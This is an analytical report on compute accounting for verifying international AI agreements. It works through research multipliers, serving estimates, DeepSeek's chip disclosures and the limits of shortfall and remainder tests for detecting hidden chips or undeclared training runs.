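A developer can spend more on R&D compute even as its final training runs use less. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that this happened at OpenAI. The company's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, yet GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5.

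This happened because developers changed how they train models. In pre-training, a model learns from a huge amount of text, and in post-training the developer refines it for particular skills. Until late 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New post-training techniques then let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. The final run therefore needed less compute, but the research behind it needed more, because getting these techniques to work took many experiments.

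No single multiplier would have been right for both 2024 and 2025. If OpenAI's final runs had cost the same in 2025 as in 2024, about $480 million, they would have been 5.3% of R&D spending and the multiplier would have been almost 19. Epoch AI expected later models to return to larger final runs, which would lower the multiplier again.

Followers may also have lower multipliers than leaders, because a company behind the frontier can learn from others which ideas work, skip many experiments and spend more of its compute on final runs. Denain and Wu found that MiniMax fits this pattern and Z.ai does not, but they draw no firm conclusion from three companies. If the pattern holds, a state that is catching up and complying with a treaty would have a lower multiplier than OpenAI's, and a verifier who used OpenAI's would give it far too much room for unexplained work.

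### Training that is mostly inference

A growing part of training consists of inference, or running a model to produce output, though this report has so far counted the two separately. In reinforcement learning, a post-training method, the model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make the successful ones more likely. Most of the computing goes into producing the attempts.

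Chips reach a lower share of their peak speed on this work, so the same number of FLOP takes more chip-hours. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 8 million H100-hours at 35% utilisation but 28 million at 10%. For reinforcement learning, Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% utilisation in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix, so a verifier would get very different chip counts depending on which range it used.

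Synthetic data is text that one model writes to train another. Epoch AI asks whether the "training compute" of a small model should include the compute used to train the larger model that wrote its data. If it doesn't, a developer could report a modest final run when most of the compute went into a much larger, unreleased model. A fleet-wide budget would still have to include the larger model's training, either as a final run or as research.

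The larger model can also belong to someone else. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including other AI developers training on Claude's answers. Anthropic would record this use as serving, although for the buyer it was part of training a model. MiniMax's own chips did not generate Claude's answers, which may be one reason its multiplier looks low.

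The type of chip doesn't determine whether a chip-hour went to training, research or inference. *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that in October 2025 Anthropic was running Claude on a million Trainium2 chips in Amazon's Project Rainier data centres. Most of the chips served customers, and in the evenings Anthropic used some of them for training runs, which it paused during the day. A run that used 100,000 chips for ten hours a night over 90 days would take 90 million chip-hours, but a verifier who assumed it ran around the clock would count 216 million.

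Two companies can train and serve models at the same site. SpaceX said in its share prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2, where Anthropic also rents capacity. Satellite images or power readings of the site would not separate SpaceX's training from Anthropic's workloads.

Some chips are less interchangeable than this suggests. Large training runs work best when every chip finishes each step at the same time, and Colossus 1 contains several generations of chip. The investment bank Mirae Asset concluded that xAI had moved its main training to Colossus 2 for that reason, according to Tom's Hardware. Mixed sites still suit inference and small experiments. Epoch AI notes that a developer may also be unable to move chips to research if Amazon, Google or Microsoft use them to run the developer's models for their own customers. A verifier who knew the location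 and type of each chip in a fleet could therefore rule out some of them for a large training run.

### Work that nobody outside sees

Even with a perfect definition of research compute, a verifier would have almost nothing to measure. Analysts can test a released model, which has a size, a speed and a price, but an experiment that led its developer to drop an idea produces nothing that leaves the company.

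Abandoned runs are the hardest to check because, from outside, they look like secret ones. Both use thousands of chips for a long time and end without a public model, though the developer may have logs of a failed run. Anthropic warned investors that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed" and that runs can last for weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

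Internal use is growing fast. In September 2026 Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase, according to Mint, and in the third quarter the company's average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. This use runs on the same chips as paying customers' requests. The price route misses it because no one pays for the tokens. The cost route also misses it if the company books it under R&D, as Tom's Hardware's description of Anthropic's accounts suggests it does.

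A developer can give an innocent explanation for almost any amount of research compute. It could say that it ran more experiments than its rivals, had a large run fail, or put more agents to work on its own code, and an outside analyst would have no figure to contradict it with.

### If research is whatever is left over

Faced with an entry like this, an analyst might subtract everything else from the capacity:

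research = available chip-hours − serving − final training runs − idle or broken chips

Treating research as whatever compute is left over is a sensible way to describe how a company uses its chips, but it fails as a check because the unexplained remainder is always zero. A secret training run would be counted as research, and the budget would still balance.

Tom's Hardware's $5.93 billion figure for Anthropic is a leftover of this kind. Investors can use it to see roughly how much the company spends on everything except serving, but it does not show a verifier whether any of that spending is for forbidden work. Only a negative leftover could still arouse suspicion, because it would mean that serving and final runs alone exceeded the fleet's capacity.

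The multiplier only partly avoids this problem. When a verifier applies MiniMax's ratio to OpenAI, the result doesn't depend on OpenAI's capacity, so the budget can fail to balance. But the ratio comes from a company's reported R&D spending. If that company had hidden a training run among its experiments, the multiplier would include the run, and every developer judged by it would get an allowance for a hidden run. Calculating a multiplier from a company's own total and applying it to that company's budget is worse, because the result is just the total the company reported.

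### A multiplier, a cap or a list of jobs

An agreement could handle research compute in three ways, and a hypothetical developer shows how much compute each would leave unexplained. The developer has an average of one million H100e for a year, or 8.76 billion chip-hours, and its known final training runs took 400 million chip-hours, about as many as Grok 4's.

With the multiplier, research should have taken 3.4 to 9.4 times as much, or 1.4 to 3.8 billion chip-hours. The verifier needs no more cooperation for this than for estimating the final runs, but the range is 2.4 billion chip-hours wide, enough for six more runs of the same size. The low end is useful in a shortfall test because it adds 1.4 billion chip-hours to the known uses. With the high end, almost any unexplained work would pass a remainder test.

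A cap on research compute would give the remainder test a fixed number in place of its weakest estimate. The parties might agree, for example, that no developer may use more than 2.5 billion chip-hours a year on research. A developer would then have to account for the other 6.26 billion as serving, final runs or idle chips. But a developer whose real research took only 1.5 billion could still fit two hidden runs under the cap. The right level would also be hard to set, because a company's R&D spending can nearly double in a year, as OpenAI's did. Developers close to the limit would have a strong reason to report synthetic data generation as serving, which would be hard to challenge because the line between the two is blurred.

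The third approach asks the developer for a list of its research jobs, with the chips, dates and purpose of each, and lets the verifier pick some at random for a closer look. The logs that Dean and Larsen propose could serve as such a list. Suppose the developer lists 2.5 billion chip-hours of research and has disguised a forbidden run of 400 million as ordinary experiments, 16% of the total. If the verifier picks n chip-hours at random and examines the job behind each, its chance of landing on the disguised run at least once is

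chance = 1 − (1 − 0.16)^n

Twenty random picks from the list have a 97% chance of finding a disguised run that makes up about 16% of it. If the run were a tenth as large, or 1.6% of the list, twenty picks would find it only 28% of the time, and a 95% chance would take about 186 picks. These odds hold only if inspectors would recognise the run when they looked at it, which depends on their access inside the data centre.

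A list of jobs also avoids circular reasoning, because its total comes from adding up the jobs, not from subtracting other uses from capacity. The developer could still leave the forbidden run off the list, and sampling the listed jobs would not find it. But the list would then fall 400 million chip-hours short of the fleet's capacity, and the developer would have to claim that the chips were idle for that time.

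## When does a budget show that too few chips were declared?

The shortfall test depends heavily on the lowest plausible figure for each use, as an invented example shows.

### Three runs that pass alone and fail together

Suppose a developer declares 200,000 H100e and has that many throughout a 90-day quarter, so they can supply 432 million chip-hours. During the quarter it trains a large model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP (the size of Grok 4), a medium one with 10^26 and a small one with 2 × 10^25. It also serves many users throughout.

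At 35% utilisation, the large model needs 184,000 H100e for the 90 days, the medium one 37,000 and the small one 7,000. Each passes the single-run check, but together they need 228,000, more than the developer declared.

The developer could answer that its chips ran at 45% of their peak, which would cut the number needed for the three runs to 177,000. The table therefore gives low and high estimates in millions of chip-hours. For the training runs, the low estimate uses 45% utilisation and the high one uses 25%. The other figures are invented.

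| Use during the 90 days | Low estimate | High estimate | Running total of low estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large run | 309 | 556 | 309 |
| Medium run | 62 | 111 | 371 |
| Small run | 12 | 22 | 383 |
| Serving | 60 | 180 | 443 |
| Research compute | 20 | 150 | 463 |
| Idle or broken chips | 10 | 40 | 473 |

On the low estimates, the three runs fit within the 432 million chip-hours with 49 million to spare. Adding serving brings the total to 11 million over the budget, and the full list brings it to 41 million over. The developer must therefore have had at least 19,000 more H100e than it declared. The high estimates add up to 1,059 million chip-hours, or about 490,000 H100e, so the undeclared stock could be far larger.

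The developer could still dispute the low figures. If the large run lasted 120 days and began a month before the quarter, 25% of it falls outside the budget, and the total drops to 396 million chip-hours. If all three runs used 8-bit arithmetic, they could have taken half as many chip-hours, and the total drops to about 280 million. If the verifier could estimate serving only from revenue, the lowest plausible figure for it might be 5 million, and the total would be 418 million.

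Any one of these changes clears the developer, so the verifier can't show that too few chips were declared without knowing when each run took place, which number format it used and how many tokens of each kind the developer served.

### What DeepSeek disclosed about V3

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns DeepSeek. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company wrote that it trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s in 2.788 million chip-hours. Pre-training took 2.664 million of them, then training the model to handle longer contexts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the total comes to $5.576 million, which press reports soon treated as the cost of creating the model.

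DeepSeek had written that the figure covers only the official training run. It excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation removes or changes one part of a model to find out what that part contributes.)

Outsiders can check whether DeepSeek's reported chip-hours for V3 are plausible. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek says it pre-trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, that comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At 35% utilisation, the run would take 2.61 million chip-hours, about 2% less than DeepSeek's pre-training figure. The two figures agree well, but the check depends partly on DeepSeek's word, because outsiders can count the published model's parameters but not its training tokens.

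If all 2,048 chips ran without a break, the whole V3 run lasted 57 days. By the single-run check, V3 therefore needed about 2,000 chips. DeepSeek certainly had that many, and the dispute is about how many more it had.

### Adding serving and research

DeepSeek used its chips for several things in that period, including training V3 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3 and released in January 2025. The company later said that training R1 cost $294,000 and mostly used H800s, according to CNews' *Невзирая на санкции и запреты* (2026) ("Despite sanctions and bans"). At $2 per chip-hour, $294,000 buys 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of V3's total.

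The verifier can add to these the compute used for research, at 3.4 to 9.4 times that of the final runs, and the 1,814 chips that served customers in an average hour on 27 February 2025. The table shows how many H800s each entry would occupy on average, with training and research spread over a year. The high column allows for other final runs as large as V3 and R1 together and uses the peak number of chips serving customers.

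| Use | Low estimate (chips) | High estimate (chips) |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs of V3 and R1 | 340 | 340 |
| Other final runs in the year | 0 | 340 |
| Research compute | 1,140 | 6,300 |
| Serving | 1,810 | 2,220 |
| Total | 3,290 | 9,200 |

If DeepSeek had declared the 2,048 chips of the V3 cluster as its whole fleet, the declaration would have been too low by DeepSeek's own figures, because its service alone used 2,224 chips at the busiest time of that day.

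A declaration of 3,000 chips would also fall below the low total, but the case against it would be weaker. The table's research estimate uses ratios from other companies, and a company behind the frontier may need fewer experiments. The table also adds the chips needed for one day's serving to a yearly average for training and research. If DeepSeek did little research in February, 3,000 chips might have been enough.

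A declaration of 10,000 chips would pass even on the high estimates.

### The outside estimates

The most detailed outside estimate is in *DeepSeek Debates*, a SemiAnalysis analysis by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025). They believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. The rest would mostly be H20s, a later version for the Chinese market with much less computing power. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created DeepSeek, had also bought 10,000 older A100s in 2021.

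An H20 has about 15% of an H100's peak speed, so 30,000 of them add 4,500 H100e. The A100s add about 3,000, which brings the whole stock to roughly 28,000 H100e. The work in the budget would have occupied 12% to 33% of that.

DeepSeek's known work would fit on 10,000 chips, so the budget can't show whether SemiAnalysis was right that the company had 50,000. If SemiAnalysis was right and DeepSeek had declared only its 10,000 H800s, the shortfall test would have missed 40,000 Hopper chips.

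SemiAnalysis didn't publish the calculation behind its count, but the article mentions DeepSeek's own job advertisements, which claimed access to tens of thousands of chips. According to Patel and colleagues, DeepSeek shared its chips with High-Flyer, which used some for trading. A declaration for DeepSeek alone could therefore be much smaller than one for both companies, and both declarations could be accurate.

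Patel and colleagues also suspected that DeepSeek left the amount of computation out of its first paper on R1 because disclosing it would have revealed a larger fleet. The $294,000 cost that DeepSeek later disclosed doesn't support that suspicion, unless it excludes the cost of generating R1's training data.

### What DeepSeek and US officials have said since

In December 2025, the argument shifted from the number of chips to their type. The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported that the company was developing its next major model on several thousand Blackwells, which US rules bar Nvidia from shipping to China. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the chips first went into data centres in other countries, passed inspection there, and were then dismantled and shipped to China.

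PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?* (2025) put the number at 2,000 to 2,300 B100 and B200 chips. Nvidia called the smuggling story "far-fetched" and said it had received no tips about such data centres. PhoneArena reports that DeepSeek denied using Blackwells and said it was training the model on H800s and Huawei's Ascend 910C chips.

In February 2026 a senior US official repeated the accusation and said the Blackwells were in a DeepSeek data centre in Inner Mongolia, China, according to The Straits Times' *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. The official wouldn't say how the government knew. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said it was not aware of the circumstances, according to The Telegraph India's article of the same title.

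DeepSeek released the model, V4, in April. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, gives enough detail to estimate the training computation. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. V4-Flash has 13 billion and was trained on 32 trillion. The six-FLOP rule gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for V4-Pro and 2.5 × 10^24 for V4-Flash. Together they would take about 9.7 million H100-hours at 35% utilisation, three and a half times V3's total.

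DeepSeek's account of its chips can be tested against that figure. If it had the 10,000 H800s that SemiAnalysis credited it with, they could supply 87.6 million chip-hours in a year. The multiplier puts all R&D for V4 at between 43 and 101 million chip-hours. The low estimate is about half of what the H800s could supply, so they could have done the training and the research without any Blackwells.

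Huawei chips might have covered the serving. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) examines a leaked transcript of DeepSeek's meeting with investors in July 2026. According to the transcript, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series.

Cunningham estimates from revenue and prices that DeepSeek's paying customers used 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. If most of them used V4-Flash, 16,000 Huawei chips could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day. If they all used V4-Pro, the same chips could process only 3.1 to 4.8 trillion, and meeting demand of 10 trillion would take 33,000 to 52,000 chips. A verifier testing for a shortfall has to assume low demand and the smaller model, V4-Flash, and under those assumptions DeepSeek passes again.

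The answer would change if DeepSeek claimed to have trained V4 entirely on its Huawei chips. Cunningham accepts four Ascends to one GB300 as a fair ratio for serving, but in training he expects one GB300 to do the work of eight to ten Ascends. At that ratio, 16,000 Ascends do the work of 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s.

### Evidence from the model itself

The strongest evidence that DeepSeek used Blackwells came from a study of the published models rather than a count of chip-hours. A developer starts training by filling the model with random numbers. These numbers depend partly on how many processor cores the chip has, and traces of them survive training. In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* described a search for the chip layouts that would reproduce the traces.

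V3 matched the Hopper generation, as DeepSeek had disclosed. V4-Flash matched the B200 or B300, and V4-Pro matched the GB200 or GB300. Unemployment Labs searched about 6 trillion combinations of layout and starting number. With that many combinations, the best match by chance should reach about 8 sigma (a measure of distance from random variation). The strongest evidence for each of the six models it linked to Blackwell was between 49 and 1,385 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had named their chips.

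If this is right, either DeepSeek's denial was wrong or DeepSeek changed chips later. The press reports described B100s and B200s, but V4-Pro matches the GB200 or GB300, so either the reports had the wrong type or DeepSeek also had other Blackwells.

The fingerprint identifies the chip that produced the starting numbers, and Unemployment Labs infers that the same kind of chip did the training. The fingerprint doesn't show where the chips were, how DeepSeek got access to them or whether anyone broke the law.

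The budget doesn't show how many chips there were. Unemployment Labs estimates 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells for V4-Pro, but its range is 750 to 6,000, and the estimate uses the same arithmetic as the single-run check. The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. Even 2,500 GB200s need only about 5 megawatts for computing, so a search for unusual power use could easily miss them.

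Some doubt that smuggled chips explain DeepSeek's progress. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* argues that DeepSeek, more than any other Chinese laboratory, set out to prove that Chinese chips work, while others relied on smuggled chips or on Nvidia chips in foreign clouds. DeepSeek may have used both Nvidia and Chinese chips, for example by training V4 on Nvidia Blackwells and refining or serving it on Huawei Ascends. The V4 report mentions testing one software component on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. But Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found that DeepSeek had not disclosed any training on Ascends in its model descriptions or technical reports, although the press had widely reported it.

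A budget could not have settled this argument. The 2,048 H800s that trained V3 could have supplied V4's 9.7 million chip-hours in about 200 days, well within the 16 months between the two releases. Old and new chips can do the same work, so the total work doesn't reveal which type of chip did it. A verifier who suspects undeclared chips of a particular type needs evidence like the fingerprint, which works only for models that the developer has published.

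### Explanations that involve no hidden chips

A developer whose budget shows a shortfall may have hidden nothing, because it might have rented the missing chips from an owner who had the duty to declare them. Chinese developers could plausibly have done this. US officials feared that Chinese firms were buying Blackwells through overseas subsidiaries (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*). *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (Outlook India, 2026) lists overseas data centres as a possible route. Renting Blackwells abroad appears to be legal, according to *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (The Vanguard, 2026).

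Rented fleets can be very large. Unemployment Labs cites a Wall Street Journal report about some 36,000 Blackwells going into Malaysian data centres for ByteDance, another Chinese company, to use. That is around 90,000 H100e, more than three times SemiAnalysis's estimate of DeepSeek's entire stock.

Unlike hidden chips, rented chips leave records. Their owner can count them, and there should be a contract, invoices and a log of the hours used. The verifier can add those hours to the fleet's capacity and check whether they make up the shortfall. The records have to cover the weeks when the work took place because, if The Information's account is right, chips can pass an inspection abroad and be in China a few months later.

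A partner may also have served some of the customers, as Microsoft does for OpenAI on Azure. If the partner supplies its token count, the verifier can subtract it from the total. The developer's accounts give a rougher indication, because they show a share of revenue or a licence fee for the partner's serving but no matching computing cost.

The developer of an open model may not know who is serving it. Cunningham reports that OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to companies that run AI models, sends about 1.1 trillion tokens a day to DeepSeek's three leading models. At the speed DeepSeek achieved in February 2025, that traffic would occupy about 2,600 H800s. But any company can download the models and serve them, so some or all of those chips may belong to other companies. OpenRouter knows which company handled each request, so the verifier could use its records to separate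 the traffic DeepSeek served from the rest. Without those records, the verifier should leave the traffic out of the low estimate.

The developer may have used a more efficient method than the verifier assumed. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse and took 30.84 million H100-hours to train, 11 times as many as V3. A verifier who knew only how well V3 performed might have assumed that it took as much computing as Llama. Doing that much computing in the 57 days V3 took to train would have required about 22,700 chips, so a truthful declaration of 10,000 would have looked false.

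Most of the difference comes from V3's design, which passes each token through 37 billion parameters, compared with Llama's 405 billion. Serving requirements can change just as quickly. With a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the cache that the previous model, V3.2, needed. A verifier who applied V3.2's figures to V4-Pro would overestimate the operations per token almost fourfold.

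Claims of efficiency are fairly easy to test. Anyone can run a public model and measure how fast it serves. For training, the verifier could ask the developer to repeat a small part of the run. DeepSeek reported 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, so a billion tokens should take 180 chip-hours, or about five minutes on the V3 cluster. A developer that had invented its efficiency figure to hide chips would find it hard to match that speed. If the repeat did go as fast as claimed, the verifier would only have to establish how many tokens the full run used.

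Finally, the developer may have trained its model on another model's output (distillation), so that another company's chips did part of the computing. The US official who accused DeepSeek of using Blackwells also said the new model had probably relied on distilling models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Patel and colleagues suspected in 2025 that some of DeepSeek's data came from OpenAI's models.

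Distillation can also happen within one company. V3's 5,000 hours of post-training included distillation from an early version of R1, and V3's total excludes the hours spent training that version.

The company whose model supplied the output has the best evidence of distillation, because its logs record who asked for what. The trained model offers only weak clues. Denain and Wu mention a test in which GLM-5, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, often identified itself as Claude. They give this little weight, since the model could have picked up the habit from AI-written text on the web. Distillation matters less when the verifier has estimated the computation from parameters and tokens, because that estimate is harder to distort than one based on the model's performance.

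### Which declarations only a budget can catch

In the invented example, the single-run check rejects any declaration below 143,000 H100e, which is what the large run needs at 45% utilisation. The budget rejects any declaration below 219,000, so it improves on the single-run check only for declarations between those two numbers. The gap between them equals the sum of the low estimates for everything except the large run.

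The gap is wide only if the other uses are large and took place at the same time as the training run. DeepSeek presumably finished training V3 before it published the results in December 2024, and the serving figures come from February 2025, so one set of chips could have done both jobs in turn. The firmest addition that the serving figures make to the single-run check is 176 chips, the number by which peak serving use exceeded the V3 training cluster.

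Research and inference also need firm lower bounds. Research compute seldom has one, but inference is more likely to, since customers and accountants keep records of it.

Anthropic is close to the best case for the method. Based on its reported costs, serving its models took at least 224,000 H100e in the first half of 2026. If it had also trained a model the size of Grok 4 over 90 days of that period, the single-run check would require 143,000 H100e and the budget would require at least 367,000. A declaration of 200,000 would pass the single-run check but fail the budget. A declaration of 400,000 would pass both, although it is only a third of Epoch AI's estimate of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

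## Can a budget reveal an undeclared run on declared chips?

A developer can declare all its chips and still break an agreement by using some of them for an undeclared training run. If the developer never releases the model, the verifier has nothing to test with the single-run check. The remainder test might still find the run as chip-hours that the known uses don't account for.

Capacity is easier to estimate here than in a search for hidden chips, because the verifier can start from the declared stock. Most of the error therefore comes from estimating how much of that capacity each use took. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, states would update their chip registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, so inspectors would know roughly when each batch arrived. The draft also treats broken chips as working until inspectors certify their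 destruction. This stops a state from writing off chips that still run, but it also counts some chip-hours that nobody could have used.

### How much of a fleet's year a run takes

A fleet averaging one million H100e over a year would be slightly larger than Epoch AI's estimates imply for OpenAI in 2025. At 35% utilisation, it would perform 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.35 = 3.5 × 10^20 FLOP per second. A run the size of Grok 4's, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would occupy the whole fleet for 16.5 days, or 4.5% of the year.

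Scher and colleagues propose far lower limits. Their draft would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek used for V3. It would also ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP, which would include any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. Developers would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance and get inspectors' approval, while smaller runs would need neither. They chose 10^24 because they don't expect models trained with less to be dangerous, given the methods of 2025, and because they wanted some margin for better methods. By their count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit by mid-2025.

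| Run | FLOP | Time on one million H100e | Share of the fleet's year | H100e needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 16.5 days | 4.5% | 45,300 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.6 hours | 0.03% | 299 |
| Proposed limit on training | 10^24 | 48 minutes | 0.009% | 91 |
| Proposed limit on post-training | 10^23 | 5 minutes | 0.0009% | 9 |
| Proposed threshold for reporting | 10^22 | 29 seconds | 0.00009% | 1 |

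A developer with a million H100e could reach the proposed training limit by running 91 of them for a year. It would probably have more chips than that out of order on any given day.

The draft's counting rule shortens the time further. It uses either the 16-bit equivalent or the total operations in whatever format the chips used, whichever is higher. A run in 8-bit arithmetic therefore reaches the limit after 10^24 8-bit operations, which H100s can perform in about 24 minutes at the same utilisation.

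Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently. At 10% utilisation, 10^23 FLOP would take the million H100e about 17 minutes. But most of that time goes on inference, which a developer could easily record as serving.

### How large an error the test can tolerate

Suppose no chips are idle and the developer hides a run of R chip-hours. The capacity then equals the true uses plus R, so

smallest possible remainder = R − (highest estimate of the uses − true uses)

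The test finds an undeclared run only if its size, R, is larger than the amount by which the verifier's highest estimate of the declared uses exceeds their true total. The developer knows that total and the verifier doesn't. A developer whose declared uses are near the bottom of the plausible range has the most room to hide a run, so the verifier can be sure of catching only runs larger than the width of the range.

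The ranges found so far are very wide. The table below is for the same developer as before, with one million H100e, a yearly capacity of 8.76 billion chip-hours and known final training runs of 400 million chip-hours. It uses the multiplier to estimate research and Anthropic's range for the first half of 2026 to estimate serving, assuming that range held all year. The figures are in billions of chip-hours.

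| Use | Lowest | Highest | Width of the range | Grok-sized runs that fit in the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Serving, from reported costs | 2.0 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 6.9 |
| Research, from the multiplier | 1.4 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| Total | 3.7 | 8.9 | 5.1 | 12.9 |

The highest total is more than the fleet could supply, so the verifier can't show that any chip-hours are unexplained. The lowest total leaves 5 billion chip-hours unaccounted for, enough for a dozen runs the size of Grok 4's or more than 6,000 runs at the proposed limit.

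Better disclosure would narrow these ranges. With token counts as detailed as DeepSeek's, doubling the three predictions of its chip use would have overestimated it by 6% to 29%. If serving takes half of a million-H100e fleet, that 23-point spread equals about a billion chip-hours a year, or two and a half Grok-sized runs. This test makes the method look more accurate than it is, because the doubling rule comes from the same day's data.

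A complete list of research jobs could replace the multiplier and, if the verifier could trust it, would remove most of the range in the estimate of research compute. With that list and serving data as detailed as DeepSeek's, a verifier might cut the total error to about a tenth of the fleet's annual compute. The smallest run it could be sure of finding would then be about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, twice the size of Grok 4's.

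Baker and colleagues reason that if declared uses account for a high enough share of the computing in a set of clusters, the owner can't have done large-scale undeclared work there. For this fleet, declared uses would have to account for 95.5% of the computing to rule out a Grok-sized run, and 99.991% to rule out a run at the proposed training limit.

A higher limit would make the test easier to pass honestly and easier to enforce, but only for a while. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year as training methods improve. OpenAI's fleet grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. If both trends continued, training a model as capable as Grok 4 would take 4.5% of the fleet's time in one year and less than 0.4% in the next. Partly for this reason, the draft would restrict research into better training methods.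 It would also let the parties cap chip production.

### Where the accounts can settle the matter

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on the role of cloud companies in AI regulation, describes the simplest use of compute accounting. The total computation a customer has used is an upper bound on any single workload, even if nobody knows what the workload was. At 35% utilisation, performing 10^24 FLOP in a year takes at least 91 H100e, so a verifier who is sure that a stock is smaller than that can rule out such a run without a budget.

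The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100e unmonitored for the same reason. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 16 would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation. At 35% of 16-bit peak speed, it would take 5.7 years.

Somewhat larger fleets are where a budget is most useful:

| Fleet (H100e) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Share of the fleet's year |
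|---|---|---|
| 100 | 331 days | 91% |
| 1,000 | 33 days | 9% |
| 10,000 | 3.3 days | 0.9% |
| 100,000 | 8 hours | 0.09% |
| 1,000,000 | 48 minutes | 0.009% |

With a total error of 10% of the year, the remainder test could enforce the 10^24 limit on fleets of up to about 900 H100e. Reducing the error to 1% would raise that to about 9,000 H100e. Frontier developers have fleets a hundred times larger than this.

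Dividing a large fleet into small clusters and drawing up a budget for each one works if a run has to stay inside one cluster. If the developer can spread the run over a thousand clusters of 1,000 H100e, it has to hide only 0.009% of each cluster's annual compute, and the verifier gains nothing from the separate budgets.

Shorter accounting periods have a similar weakness. A run of 10^24 FLOP is 0.24% of what the million H100e can do in two weeks and 3.3% of what they can do in a day, so daily accounts might catch a developer who did the whole run in a day. But a developer could spread the run over several months on a few hundred chips and stay far below the error in every period.

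An undeclared run is harder to detect when more legitimate work surrounds it. If an owner declares a data centre switched off, any substantial computing there breaks the declaration. Scher and colleagues' draft would require owners to switch off chips whenever inspectors couldn't get enough assurance about what the chips were doing. A data centre that runs one openly specified model at a steady load is harder to check than an idle one, but much easier than a shared fleet like Anthropic's, where customers, experiments and training runs all use the same chips.

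### Chips that serve by day and train by night

An annual budget treats all chip-hours alike, but customer demand rises and falls through the day, so a developer with enough chips for its busiest hour has spare chips most of the time. DeepSeek's service used 23% more nodes at its peak than on average. With the same pattern, a developer whose customers need 500,000 H100e on average would need about 613,000 at the busiest time. It would have an average of 113,000 H100e to spare, which adds up to 990 million chip-hours over a year, enough for two and a half runs the size of Grok 4's.

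The remainder test has to treat that reserve as idle time, but DeepSeek and Anthropic both switched some of their chips to training at night. Albergotti didn't report how many of Anthropic's million Trainium2 chips did so. A fifth of them would equal about 133,000 H100e, which could reach the proposed training limit in six hours. At ten hours a night for a year, they could supply about 490 million H100e-hours, more than Grok 4's run took.

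Annual averages don't show what a developer did with its spare chips. Two developers could each serve an average of 500,000 H100e of demand from a stock of 613,000, and their yearly serving figures would be identical even if one left its spare chips idle at night and the other trained a model on them. Hourly token counts would show a verifier how many chips were not needed for serving each hour, but not whether those chips were running something else.

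Power readings might help reveal an undeclared run. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, showed on simulated data that readings from a whole-facility meter can usually distinguish a large training run from declared inference. Their measurements of one type of Nvidia chip, in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), suggest that power draw alone puts only a weak limit on the amount of hidden computing.

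When demand exceeds supply, as Anthropic says it did in 2026, a developer has less spare capacity and would have to turn away customers to make a hidden run. This might deter a very large run, since a Grok-sized one uses about $800 million worth of chip-hours at $2 each. A run of 10^24 FLOP uses about $1.6 million worth, which Anthropic would hardly notice in a quarterly bill of $9.9 billion.

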